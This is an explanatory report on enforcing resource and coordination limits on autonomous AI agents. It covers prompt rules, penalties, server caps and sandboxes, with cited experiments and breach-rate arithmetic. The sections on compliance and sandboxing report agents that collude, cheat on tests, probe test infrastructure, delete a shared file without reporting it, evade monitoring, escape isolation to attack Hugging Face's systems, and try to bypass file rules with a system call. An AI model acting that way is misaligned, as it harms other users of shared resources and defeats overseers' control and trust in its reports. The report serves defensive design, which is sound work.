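# Enforcing resource and coordination limits on autonomous AI agents

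## What is being limited, and what can enforce it

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and reads the result, with little or no human help. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and individuals use them to manage email and calendars. Several agents often use the same AI provider account, database, bank balance or project files at once, so one agent can use up or block what the others need. Agents that exchange messages or start other agents can also end up acting together in ways that nobody approved.

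Resource limits and coordination limits are the rules against these two problems. Such a rule may be a sentence in an agent's instructions, a charge after a breach, or a server that rejects the request. Anyone relying on the rule needs to know which it is, and finding out requires looking at what happens between the model's output and its effect in the world.

### From a model's output to an effect

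A language model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning, acting and observing, and adds that a word like "plans" describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about human-like intent. The same applies to saying that an agent "chooses" to follow a rule.

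Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace a single request through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, and its relatives. The user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. With the possible checks marked, the path runs roughly like this:

1. The message reaches a gateway. The gateway can compare the sender with a list of people who may address the agent, and drop the message if the sender is not on it.
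2. The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its stored memory (the user's location, for instance), descriptions of the available tools, and the request. Nothing at this stage can refuse an action. The prompt only influences what the model writes next.
3. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text with the name of the weather tool and its arguments. The world has not changed yet. Before running the call, the harness can check the tool against a list, check the arguments, ask a human for approval, or stop because the agent has reached its maximum number of steps.
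4. The harness runs the tool, and a request leaves the machine. A network filter can block addresses that nobody has approved. The weather service can check the credential (the secret that proves the agent's right to ask) and how many requests have come in on that credential today.
5. The forecast comes back, the harness adds it to the conversation, and the model writes a second call, this time to save a file. The operating system can refuse the write. Inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks, most of the disk is out of reach anyway.
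6. The model signals that it has finished, and the harness sends a reply through the gateway.

An enforcement point is a component that examines a request and can refuse it. Its location matters a great deal for shared resources. The weather service receives requests from every agent on the account, so it can keep one total for all of them. A harness that handles only one agent's calls can track that total only by consulting a counter that all the harnesses share.

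The agent may also be able to edit a check in step 3, which would make the check an unreliable barrier. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents of this type and found that in all of them the code controlling file access ran at the same privilege level as the code processing incoming text. Some agents of this type can also modify their own code.

### Two things to limit

A resource limit caps how much an agent may use or hold. Suppose ten agents share 10,000 credits a day for calls to a paid API, the interface through which programs use a service. One agent gets stuck retrying a failed call and uses all the credits by mid-morning, leaving none for the other nine. A daily cap on each agent's total use, or budget, would have contained the damage. A database that accepts a hundred connections at a time needs different limits. Connections can be reused once an agent releases them,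 but an agent that opens all hundred and keeps them open shuts everyone else out. A daily budget does little to prevent this. It is more useful to cap how many connections an agent holds at once and for how long.

A coordination limit restricts which agents may act together, and how. For example, the agent that prepares invoices may message the agent that checks them but not the agent that pays them. Another limit might let a coding agent start at most five sub-agents. If every sub-agent may also start five, four generations produce 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 new agents without any of them breaking the rule. The rule has to either cap the total across all generations or bar sub-agents from starting their own. Since each new agent spends credits, this coordination limit also protects a resource.

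A ban on direct messages between agents leaves indirect channels open. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both read and write. In mid-2026 they found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, but that agents working for different people in the same organisation could interact through documents, calendars and code.

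### Cooperative, penalty-backed and mandatory limits

Take an action that a rule forbids, and suppose the agent attempts it anyway. What happens next defines the kind of limit.

If an agent tries to breach a cooperative limit, the action takes effect, because only the agent's own choice stood in the way. The action also takes effect under a penalty-backed limit, but the agent or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) faces a penalty if someone detects the breach. Under a mandatory limit, something outside the agent prevents the action, whatever the agent decides.

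A line in the prompt such as "use no more than 500 credits a day" is a cooperative limit, even if it is written in capital letters or the agent always obeyed it in testing. Pirch and colleagues point out that such written guidance acts only through the model, so later text in the conversation can override it. An agent that is not inclined to break the rule may still do so if it has no accurate count of the credits it has spent.

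Suppose the operator charges a fine for every credit above 500. This is a penalty-backed limit, and the operator can collect the fine only after the credits are spent. If a breach brings the agent a gain *g* and leads with probability *p* to a penalty of size *c*, the penalty deters an agent that weighs penalties against gains only when *p* × *c* is greater than *g*. Many agents may not weigh them that way. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. The fine may still give the principal a reason to repair the agent or switch it off.

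If instead the server refuses the 501st credit, the limit is mandatory, because the agent cannot get past it by retrying or arguing. But the server can limit only what it counts. An agent that can obtain a second credential gets another 500 credits, so a claim that a limit is mandatory is incomplete unless it specifies which agent, resource and access routes the limit covers.

A provider that sells extra credits at ten times the normal price has set a penalty-backed limit, even though the charge is automatic and certain. Some limits change from one kind to another. If a provider locks the account after the first overrun, the limit is penalty-backed for that overrun and mandatory afterwards.

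Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the first two kinds in an experiment. Pairs of agents played firms in a simulated market, each deciding how much of several goods to produce. Without any rule, they tended to divide the market between them. A second condition added a written prohibition of collusion to the prompt. In a third, outside software monitored the market results and imposed sanctions under published rules, without altering the agents' decisions. Each condition had 90 runs, across six pairings of models. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement over having no rule. With sanctions, the share of runs with severe collusion was 5.6 percent, against 50 percent with no rule. The experiment used a single simulated market in which collusion is profitable, so it provides little evidence of how agents treat written rules when they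 have nothing to gain from a breach. Severe collusion still occurred in about five of the runs with sanctions, as one should expect, because a limit backed by penalties leaves the forbidden outcome possible.

In the 1990s, personal computers moved from cooperative to mandatory limits on processor time. Windows 3.1 used cooperative multitasking, in which a program had to offer regularly to give up the processor by calling one of a few system functions. Microsoft's *Introduction to Nonpreemptive Multitasking in Windows* warned developers that a program that never made these calls could keep the processor indefinitely, and described such a program as "very impolite". One long calculation was enough to cause this, even without malice. Under preemptive multitasking, the operating system takes the processor away from a running program without the program's help. Windows 95 did this for newer, 32-bit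 programs but, according to *Process Scheduling and Multitasking*, still treated older 16-bit programs cooperatively for compatibility, so both kinds of limit applied to the same processor.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the standard requirements in computer security for a check that must hold against a program trying to get around it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some user would run hostile programs on it. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, in which every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program goes through a mechanism that compares it with a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must have three properties.

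- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two properties hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system then in use. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a sort of reference monitor. But programs called the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers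 had already broken into it several times.

Agents fail the same requirements. Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as the untrusted user. On that view, a harness that allows only approved tools is inadequate if one of them is an unrestricted command line, because the agent can use it to reach files and networks that the list of tools was supposed to protect. A second language model that screens the first one's requests may catch a good deal, but it does not meet the third requirement because nobody can test a language model completely.

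Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes the system has reliably identified every user, nobody has tampered with the equipment or communication lines, and the hardware works. The first assumption is a problem for agents because a server treats ten agents that share one credential as a single user, so it can't enforce a cap on each agent. Anderson's list also records kinds of access, such as reading or writing, but not amounts. Enforcing a budget therefore also requires a running count, which needs the same protection as the check.

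### Older uses of the same words

Security engineers use "mandatory" in a narrower sense. Definitions collected by NIST, the US standards institute, describe mandatory access control as a policy that a system applies uniformly to all users and all data, often by comparing a label on the data, such as "secret", with the requester's clearance. The owner of a file cannot change the outcome. Under discretionary access control, as the US National Computer Security Center defined it, a user with access to information can pass it to others.

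A limit on an agent is mandatory as long as the agent cannot change it. It does not need labels, and an administrator may give one agent 500 credits and another 5,000, then change both figures tomorrow. Even discretionary file permissions can set a mandatory limit if the agent runs under an account that does not own the files. Under the owner's account, the agent could grant itself access, so the limit would be cooperative again. When there are several agents, one that may read a customer list can still copy it into a message to one that may not.

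Research on multi-agent systems distinguishes regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, from enforcement, which allows the breach and responds with a sanction. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the distinction to Jones and Sergot. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues) illustrates it with a railway station, where gates keep out travellers without tickets and fines punish those who get in. The paper also builds both mechanisms into a small programming language. In its example program, standing on the platform without a ticket is a violation that triggers a ten-euro fine. Being on the train without a ticket would produce a special marker, and the system never carries out an action whose result would contain that marker.

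Regimentation therefore corresponds to a mandatory limit and enforcement to a penalty-backed one. The term "enforcement" can mislead newcomers, because an enforcement point in a computer system blocks forbidden actions rather than penalizing them. Noriega and colleagues use "regulation" instead, and define it as getting agents to choose compliance when they could do otherwise. This definition is broad enough to include cooperative limits.

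Much of this literature favors sanctions over gates. Dastani and colleagues object that regimentation drastically reduces the agents' autonomy, and *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who must break the speed limit in an emergency. The objection carries less weight for an operator's own agents, whose autonomy matters only for the work it makes possible, but a cap that stops an agent halfway through repairing a database still does real harm. Sanctions work only if someone can observe the breach.

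The other argument for sanctions is that gates are often unavailable. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) says that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, mention the duty to return library books within two weeks, which no gate can enforce. They also describe a middle course, in which the system lets an action happen, checks a condition later and reverses the action if the condition fails, as a database does when it rolls back a conflicting update. This works only for reversible actions.

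Computing resources are easier to take back than library books, because a server can close an idle connection and a credential can expire by itself. Noriega and colleagues place the boundary of what a system can enforce where its own records end. For example, a bank can make an overdraft impossible, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. An agent run by another company is outside that boundary for most purposes. Two agents that divide a market without exchanging a message are also partly outside it, because each quantity they choose is acceptable on its own, and a server that checks one request at a time has no basis for refusing it.

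## Deciding which limits can rest on the agents' cooperation

A cooperative limit takes only a sentence in the prompt and needs no enforcement point. It can also cover conduct that a server would not detect, such as calling an expensive model only after a cheaper one has failed. An operator who can tolerate an occasional breach may reasonably rely on it alone. Some of the evidence on how often to expect breaches comes from agents given no limit, and some comes from agents given a written rule.

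### Restraint without a stated limit

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four copies of one model would sustain a shared energy reserve. Each copy ran a small site that produced electricity by day and used it at night. A site that stored its whole daytime surplus in a private battery still fell 2.75 kWh short of its 10 kWh nightly demand, so the four together lacked 11 kWh. They could request that energy from the reserve, switch off some flexible demand, or put part of their daytime surplus into the reserve for later. The utility grid covered any remaining shortfall, at a cost.

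The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started half full and refilled every day by

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

where *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* is the regeneration rate. Refilling is fastest at half capacity, where it equals *rK*/4, and stops altogether when the reserve is empty. The experiment compared four regeneration rates, each fixed for a whole run. At the highest, the reserve could regain 13.75 kWh a day, comfortably more than the 11 kWh the agents lacked. The next rate gave exactly 11 kWh, and the two lowest gave 10 and 9.17 kWh.

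The agents could not exchange messages or see what the others had put in or taken out. Their instructions were to keep their own service running throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no cap and no request to preserve the reserve. The experiment therefore measured unprompted restraint and provides little evidence of how agents treat a stated limit.

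The table shows how far the reserve was below half capacity at the end of each night, as a fraction of half capacity, averaged over 24 rounds. Nights at or above half capacity count as zero. Each model's figure is the mean of ten runs. The last two rows are calculated for purely self-interested users and differ in how much weight those users give each round relative to the one before.

| | Peak refill 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
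|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested users, weight 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Self-interested users, weight 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At the lowest rate, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve, typically between rounds 14 and 20. More than 93 percent of the energy the agents had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run, so the same agents that drew too much early ran short later. Even a small excess could empty the reserve. GPT-5.4-mini's requests in the first 12 rounds averaged only 1.04 times the peak refill, yet all ten of its runs emptied the reserve, because a reserve below half capacity refills more slowly and the same requests then exceed the refill by more.

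Very little restraint would have kept the reserve at half capacity. At the lowest rate, the shortfall was 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per agent. Ignoring wear, the agents could have covered this if each had switched off just under 5 percent of its nightly demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also searched by computer for a single policy that all four agents could follow, and found one that kept the reserve at or above half capacity in every condition. They considered only simple policies, in which an agent always contributes, saves and requests the same fractions, but one workable policy is enough to show that the agents could have sustained the reserve.

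Self-interest alone does not explain the depletion either, because self-interested users who weight each later round at 0.95 of the one before preserve the reserve for their own later use. Users who weight each later round at 0.90 drain it almost exactly as far as Grok-4.3 did. The agents thus behaved like impatient users, although poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same behavior. Extra reasoning effort cut the gap for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no reliable difference to the other two models.

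The result fits an earlier one from 2024, when Piatti and colleagues tested groups of language-model agents on a renewable resource in an environment called GovSim. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, most of those groups failed to preserve the resource. The newer experiment also shows when the problem starts. All three models looked like careful users when supply was plentiful. A pre-deployment trial on a half-idle cluster or with a generous API quota would have given the same impression, and would not have predicted how the agents behave when demand is high.

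### A written rule, with and without penalties

In the market experiment from *Institutional AI*, the agents did have a rule to follow. The experiment used a Cournot market, the textbook model in which the price falls as the firms' total output rises. The market had two products, so the two firms could avoid competing by each specialising in one. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and market shares.

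Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did 90 runs in each of the three arms and graded every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The grade depended on how far each firm had specialised and how completely one firm dominated each product, compared with what independent profit-seeking firms would do.

| Arm | Mean grade | Grade 3 or 4 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
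| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitored penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of such differences, is the gap between two means divided by the typical spread of individual results. Penalties lowered the grade by *d* = 1.28 compared with no rule and by 1.21 compared with the written prohibition, both large effects. The prohibition alone had an effect of about 0.07. That average combines changes in both directions. When the prompt forbade collusion, pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents colluded less (the grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40) and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more (it rose from 2.93 to 3.60), though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

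The penalties were applied after the fact and escalated from a warning to fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit. Over the 90 runs, the monitoring software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 runs drew at least one sanction, so the penalties had to counter collusive patterns repeatedly. Only suspension, which was used 12 times, blocked a firm's output. It forced output to zero for several rounds, which made it a mandatory limit while it lasted.

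The penalties may be somewhat less effective than they look, for two reasons. First, agents in that arm also received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties they faced and how to return to good standing. No arm had the notices without the fines, so some of the improvement may come from the repeated reminder. Second, the software penalised specialisation and dominance, the same two quantities that determined the grade, so an agent that learned to stay just under the thresholds would have scored well however it made its money.

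Written rules can still be useful, even though the written prohibition failed here. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts and checked all 1,518 records for cheating, such as looking up the published answer. With no instruction on the subject, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of cases. With the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the rate was 8.5 percent. However, eight models continued to pass exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter wording than without it. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so measuring only web searches would have overstated the benefit.

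### The case against relying on cooperation

The argument for enforcing a limit from outside has four premises.

1. An agent follows a written rule with some probability, which is below one.
2. Operators run agents many times, so even a low rate of breach makes a breach likely.
3. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same circumstances, so breaches can arrive together.
4. Some resources do not survive the first breach.

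If all four premises hold for a resource, a limit on it that relies on the agents' cooperation will eventually fail, and the failure will be harmful. But some of the premises are weaker than others, and there is a counterargument to each.

#### Compliance is a matter of probability

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the rates at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the highest was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating covers more than breaking resource limits, but the two overlap. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free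 up space in a build cache, a store of intermediate files that several software teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to find out whether agents cheat, and an operator's own tasks may offer more or less temptation. Other tests give quite different figures, so no single number is a model's compliance rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that four leading models cheated in 9.1 to 14.1 percent of its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. For ordinary work, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent and severe misreporting of success in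 about another 2 percent.

An average over scenarios can also hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. An agent that cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, has an average rate of 0.8 percent. An operator whose work resembles that one scenario has a 67 percent chance of at least one breach in five runs.

The best reply to this premise is that operators can greatly reduce the rate. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of the company's commercial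 product.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is more cautious and calls the experiments preliminary. The baseline used the light, generic prompts that the company uses to test research models. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together, and a harness can contain checks that refuse an action, so the hundredfold figure doesn't measure the effect of good wording alone. It does show that a rate measured in a bare test environment may be far too pessimistic for a carefully built product.

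#### Many runs make a breach likely

If each run breaches a limit with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Using the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list, 100 runs give

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55 percent. After 500 runs the figure is 98 percent. At 8.0 percent per run, nine runs are enough to make a breach more likely than not.

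Even a hundredfold improvement would leave a large deployment likely to see a breach. If it applied to the 0.8 percent rate, which nobody has tested, the new rate would be 0.008 percent, and the chance of at least one breach in 100 runs would fall from 55 percent to 0.8 percent. Over 10,000 runs, the chance would again be 55 percent. A company with a few hundred agents that each take on several tasks a day reaches 10,000 runs within weeks. To keep the chance below 1 percent over that many runs, an operator would need a rate of about one in a million, which a test with a few hundred runs cannot establish.

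A clean record proves little, as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) illustrates. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all 84 cases in which it had the strongest encouragement to break it, but a model with a true breach rate of 3.5 percent would still produce 84 clean runs about one time in twenty. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that the same model cheated 4.1 percent of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios.

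The arithmetic doesn't account for how much harm each breach does. Two hundred runs a day at a breach rate of 0.8 percent produce an average of 1.6 breaches a day. If an agent uses 50 credits too many in each breach, the operator loses an average of 80 credits a day. From a pool of 10,000, that is under 1 percent and too little to worry about.

#### Copies of one model fail together

The 55 percent figure assumes that the agents are independent, but agents built from the same model with the same prompt are not. In the energy experiment, ten separately started groups of Grok-4.3 agents made nearly the same mistake, with an average gap of 0.355 and a standard deviation of 0.001 across the ten runs at a peak refill of 10 kWh.

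Correlation between agents' failures can make a limit more or less safe, depending on how many breaches the resource can absorb. Suppose 100 copies each breach a limit with probability 0.8 percent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 55 percent. If they always act alike, it is only 0.8 percent, but then all 100 breach at once. For a resource that a single breach destroys, agents that always act alike are therefore safer by this measure. For one that can absorb five breaches, independent agents are safer, because six or more of them breach in about one batch in 6,000, compared with one in 125 for agents that always act alike. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and coinciding failures do the most harm to resources with some slack, such as a shared quota.

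Agents can also learn to break rules from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Seven percent of the agents working alone, all copies of one OpenAI model, broke the rule. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

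Rejected cheating submissions still influenced other agents. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheating submissions, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid did not test resource limits, but if they work the same way, an operator who allows an over-limit request and logs it where other agents can read it gives those agents an example to copy.

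Vaid's experiments also contain the best evidence for relying on cooperation. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a further warning cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, with 82 percent of agents still cheating after a warning. In the networks, the cheating did not carry over to a fresh task, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that some agents declined to take part in the intrusion while others went on with it, so even copies under similar conditions do not always act alike.

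In the Cournot market, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Mixing models helps only if they differ in the particular weakness at issue. Vaid's results suggest that they sometimes do. Every OpenAI model in the experiments followed an accepted cheat much more often than it cheated alone, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

#### Some resources fail at the first breach

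An operator can tolerate occasional overruns on a pool of credits, because each one uses up only a little and the pool is refilled the next day. No rate of breach is tolerable when the harm can't be undone, as when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, deletes a file that has no backup, or posts a password in public, because a penalty then comes too late to help.

This premise is true of fewer resources than it seems, because the operator can often change the resource. If the build cache in Faisal's example had kept deleted files for a day, the other team would have lost a few minutes. With backups or delayed payments, a breach that would have been a disaster is only a nuisance, whether or not the agent cooperates. These are also mandatory mechanisms, so an operator who relies on them has moved the enforcement, often to a place where it interferes less with the agent's work.

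### Why people manage it, and when agents might

Many human groups have shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water for long periods without ruining them. According to a summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Elinor Ostrom attributed this to monitoring, sanctions that start small and grow, and rules at several levels of organisation. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner reported in 1992 that people can sustain a commons by agreement with or without sanctions, so penalties are not strictly necessary, at least for people.

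The agents in the energy experiment failed, but they had no way to reach an agreement. They could not propose a quota or tell who was breaking one. Agents with a shared noticeboard and a visible record of use might do much better. Giving agents such a channel has risks, though, since they could also use it to agree on things other than saving energy.

The theory of repeated games describes when agents do better by holding back, even without outside enforcement. Suppose two agents share a pool over many rounds, and each chooses in every round to hold back or overuse it. If both hold back, each gains *R* = 3. If both overuse, each gains *P* = 1. If only one overuses, it gains *T* = 5 and the other gets less than 1. In a single round, each agent therefore gains more by overusing, whatever the other does.

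Now suppose that each agent holds back until the other overuses, and from then on overuses forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. An agent that always holds back earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that overuses straight away earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, and this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. In general the condition is

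δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With δ = 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and overuse about 5.67. With δ = 0.6, holding back is worth more, at 7.5 compared with 6.5. If an agent values all rounds equally but the game might stop at any point, δ is the probability that there will be another round. The threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to an average of two rounds, which looks easy to meet.

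It gets harder when overuse is difficult to notice. If the other agent detects a breach with probability *q*, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[(*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)]

and for *q* = 0.1 the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.91, or about 11 rounds on average. Larger groups have a related problem, because a falling total does not reveal who took too much. The self-interested users in the energy calculation preserved the scarce reserve in every tested case with a weight of at least 0.94. Nobody was punishing anybody in that calculation. Each user simply had to care enough about its own later supply.

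An agent that exists for one task has no next round, so δ for its own future is zero and it gains more by defecting (5) than by cooperating (3). A long task does not necessarily help. If both agents know which step is the last, neither has a reason to hold back on that step, so neither has a reason to hold back on the step before it, and so on back to the first. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the length of the run, but the agents still drained the reserve.

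A principal, such as a company that starts a thousand short-lived agents on one account, outlasts its agents, and a service can keep the record of use with the account instead of the agent. If yesterday's overuse lowers today's quota, the principal has a reason to repair or replace the agents that caused it. The repeated game is then between principals, and it can support restraint between them even when individual agents don't take future quotas into account.

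None of this predicts what a language model will do, because nobody knows whether models weigh payoffs as the formula assumes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test 84 times out of 84 with nothing to gain in any later round. Training and instructions can produce restraint even when the incentives favor the opposite. But they are the only support for a cooperative limit on a one-task agent, so the operator again has to rely on a measured breach rate and the number of runs.

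### Choosing the kind of limit

The following questions settle most cases, taken in this order.

1. *How bad is one breach?* Imagine that the agent breaks the limit today, in the worst way its current access allows. If the operator could not accept that outcome even once, the limit has to be mandatory and the remaining questions do not matter. If nobody can build a check for it, the agent should not have the access.

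2. *Will someone notice?* The agent's own report does not count. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models did not always admit to them and called them wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some models may genuinely have thought the action was allowed. If the breach leaves no trace in a log that the agent cannot edit, the operator can neither penalise it nor find out how often it happens, and should add the log before relying on cooperation.

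3. *Can someone undo it, and how quickly?* A server can close an idle connection in seconds. Restoring a database may take a day, during which every other agent waits. A cooperative limit is reasonable where the repair is cheap and starts before others feel the loss.

4. *How many agents are there, and how similar are they?* The operator should multiply the breach rate by the number of runs to get the expected number of breaches, and then consider separately what happens if every copy breaches at once.

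5. *Who controls the agents?* An operator can rewrite the prompt of its own agents, change their harness or switch them off. With someone else's agents it can only refuse requests at its own server, penalise the principal, or rely on voluntary conventions like the ones behind internet congestion control and robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone.

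The answers often point to combining a limit the agents are asked to follow with a higher one the server enforces. If ten agents share 10,000 credits a day, the operator could write a target of 800 credits into each prompt and have the server cut off any agent at 1,500. On a normal day the agents use 8,000 credits, and an agent with an unusually long task can exceed its target without asking permission. One runaway agent stopped at the cap brings the total to 8,700, and two bring it to 9,400, both within the pool. Three would bring it to 10,100, which exceeds the pool, so at least one agent would run short.

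Whether that is good enough depends on the fourth question. If each agent has a 0.8 percent chance of going over on a given day, independently of the others, three will go over on the same day less than once in 10,000 days. But if all ten run the same model with the same prompt, a change in the paid service that makes every call fail and retry could push all of them to the cap in one morning, with a combined demand of 15,000. An operator who cannot rule this out should set the cap at 1,000, so that ten simultaneous failures still fit within the overall limit, even though this cap will sometimes stop an agent with a legitimate need.

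Small edits can also invalidate an old measurement. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents working with an empty record broke the rule. After Vaid added one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 broke it. The sentence simply described how the system worked, and a developer might add one like it to a prompt to be helpful. An operator who relies on a cooperative limit therefore has to measure the breach rate again whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes.

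## Building a sandbox around each agent

A sandbox makes that measurement unnecessary for whatever it blocks, because the agent cannot reach a file outside it, whichever model, prompt or task the operator chooses. A program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, connect to a server or start another program. A sandbox relies on the kernel's ability to refuse these requests, which are called system calls.

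### Listing what the task needs

Building a sandbox starts with a list of the files, programs and network addresses that the task requires, since the sandbox will block everything else. An agent fixing a failing test in a Python project needs to write to the project folder, read the system's libraries, run Python and connect to a public registry of software packages. It does not need the rest of the user's home folder, where SSH keys and cloud passwords are usually stored.

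An operator cannot list in advance everything an agent will need, because the agent decides on each step after reading the result of the last one. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code. In 30.8 percent of them, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. In one session, the agent classified the sentiment of product reviews, then plotted them and modeled their topics, using different packages at each stage. An operator can be generous with packages, which do little harm if unused, and strict about writable folders and network addresses.

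The access an agent needs also shrinks during a task. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of `npm install`, which downloads packages for a JavaScript project. The command needs the network and must write to a folder called `node_modules`. The tests that run afterwards should have neither permission, so a separate list of permissions for each step is safer than one list for the whole task.

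### Restricting files

Linux offers two ways to restrict a process's access to files. The first uses namespaces, which give a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network. A launcher called bubblewrap can build a file tree that contains only the project folder and a read-only copy of the system's programs, so a process inside it cannot see the user's SSH keys.

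Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, attaches rules to a process, such as "read under `/usr`, write under the project folder", without changing the file tree. The kernel checks these rules whenever the process opens a file. A process can tighten its own Landlock rules but never loosen them, and it needs no administrator rights to set them. On macOS, Seatbelt similarly restricts processes using a written policy that the kernel enforces.

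Many sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a default in which shell commands can write only to the working folder but can read almost the whole computer. This prevents damage to other files, but the commands can still read secrets in them. A user can instead block reading in the home folder except for the project folder inside it.

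### Restricting system calls and child processes

File rules do not cover everything the kernel can do with a file. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes an agent on DeepSeek's training platform that tried to get around such rules with an obscure system call that swaps the contents of two files. The swap would have made a protected file's contents readable under another name, but instead it corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

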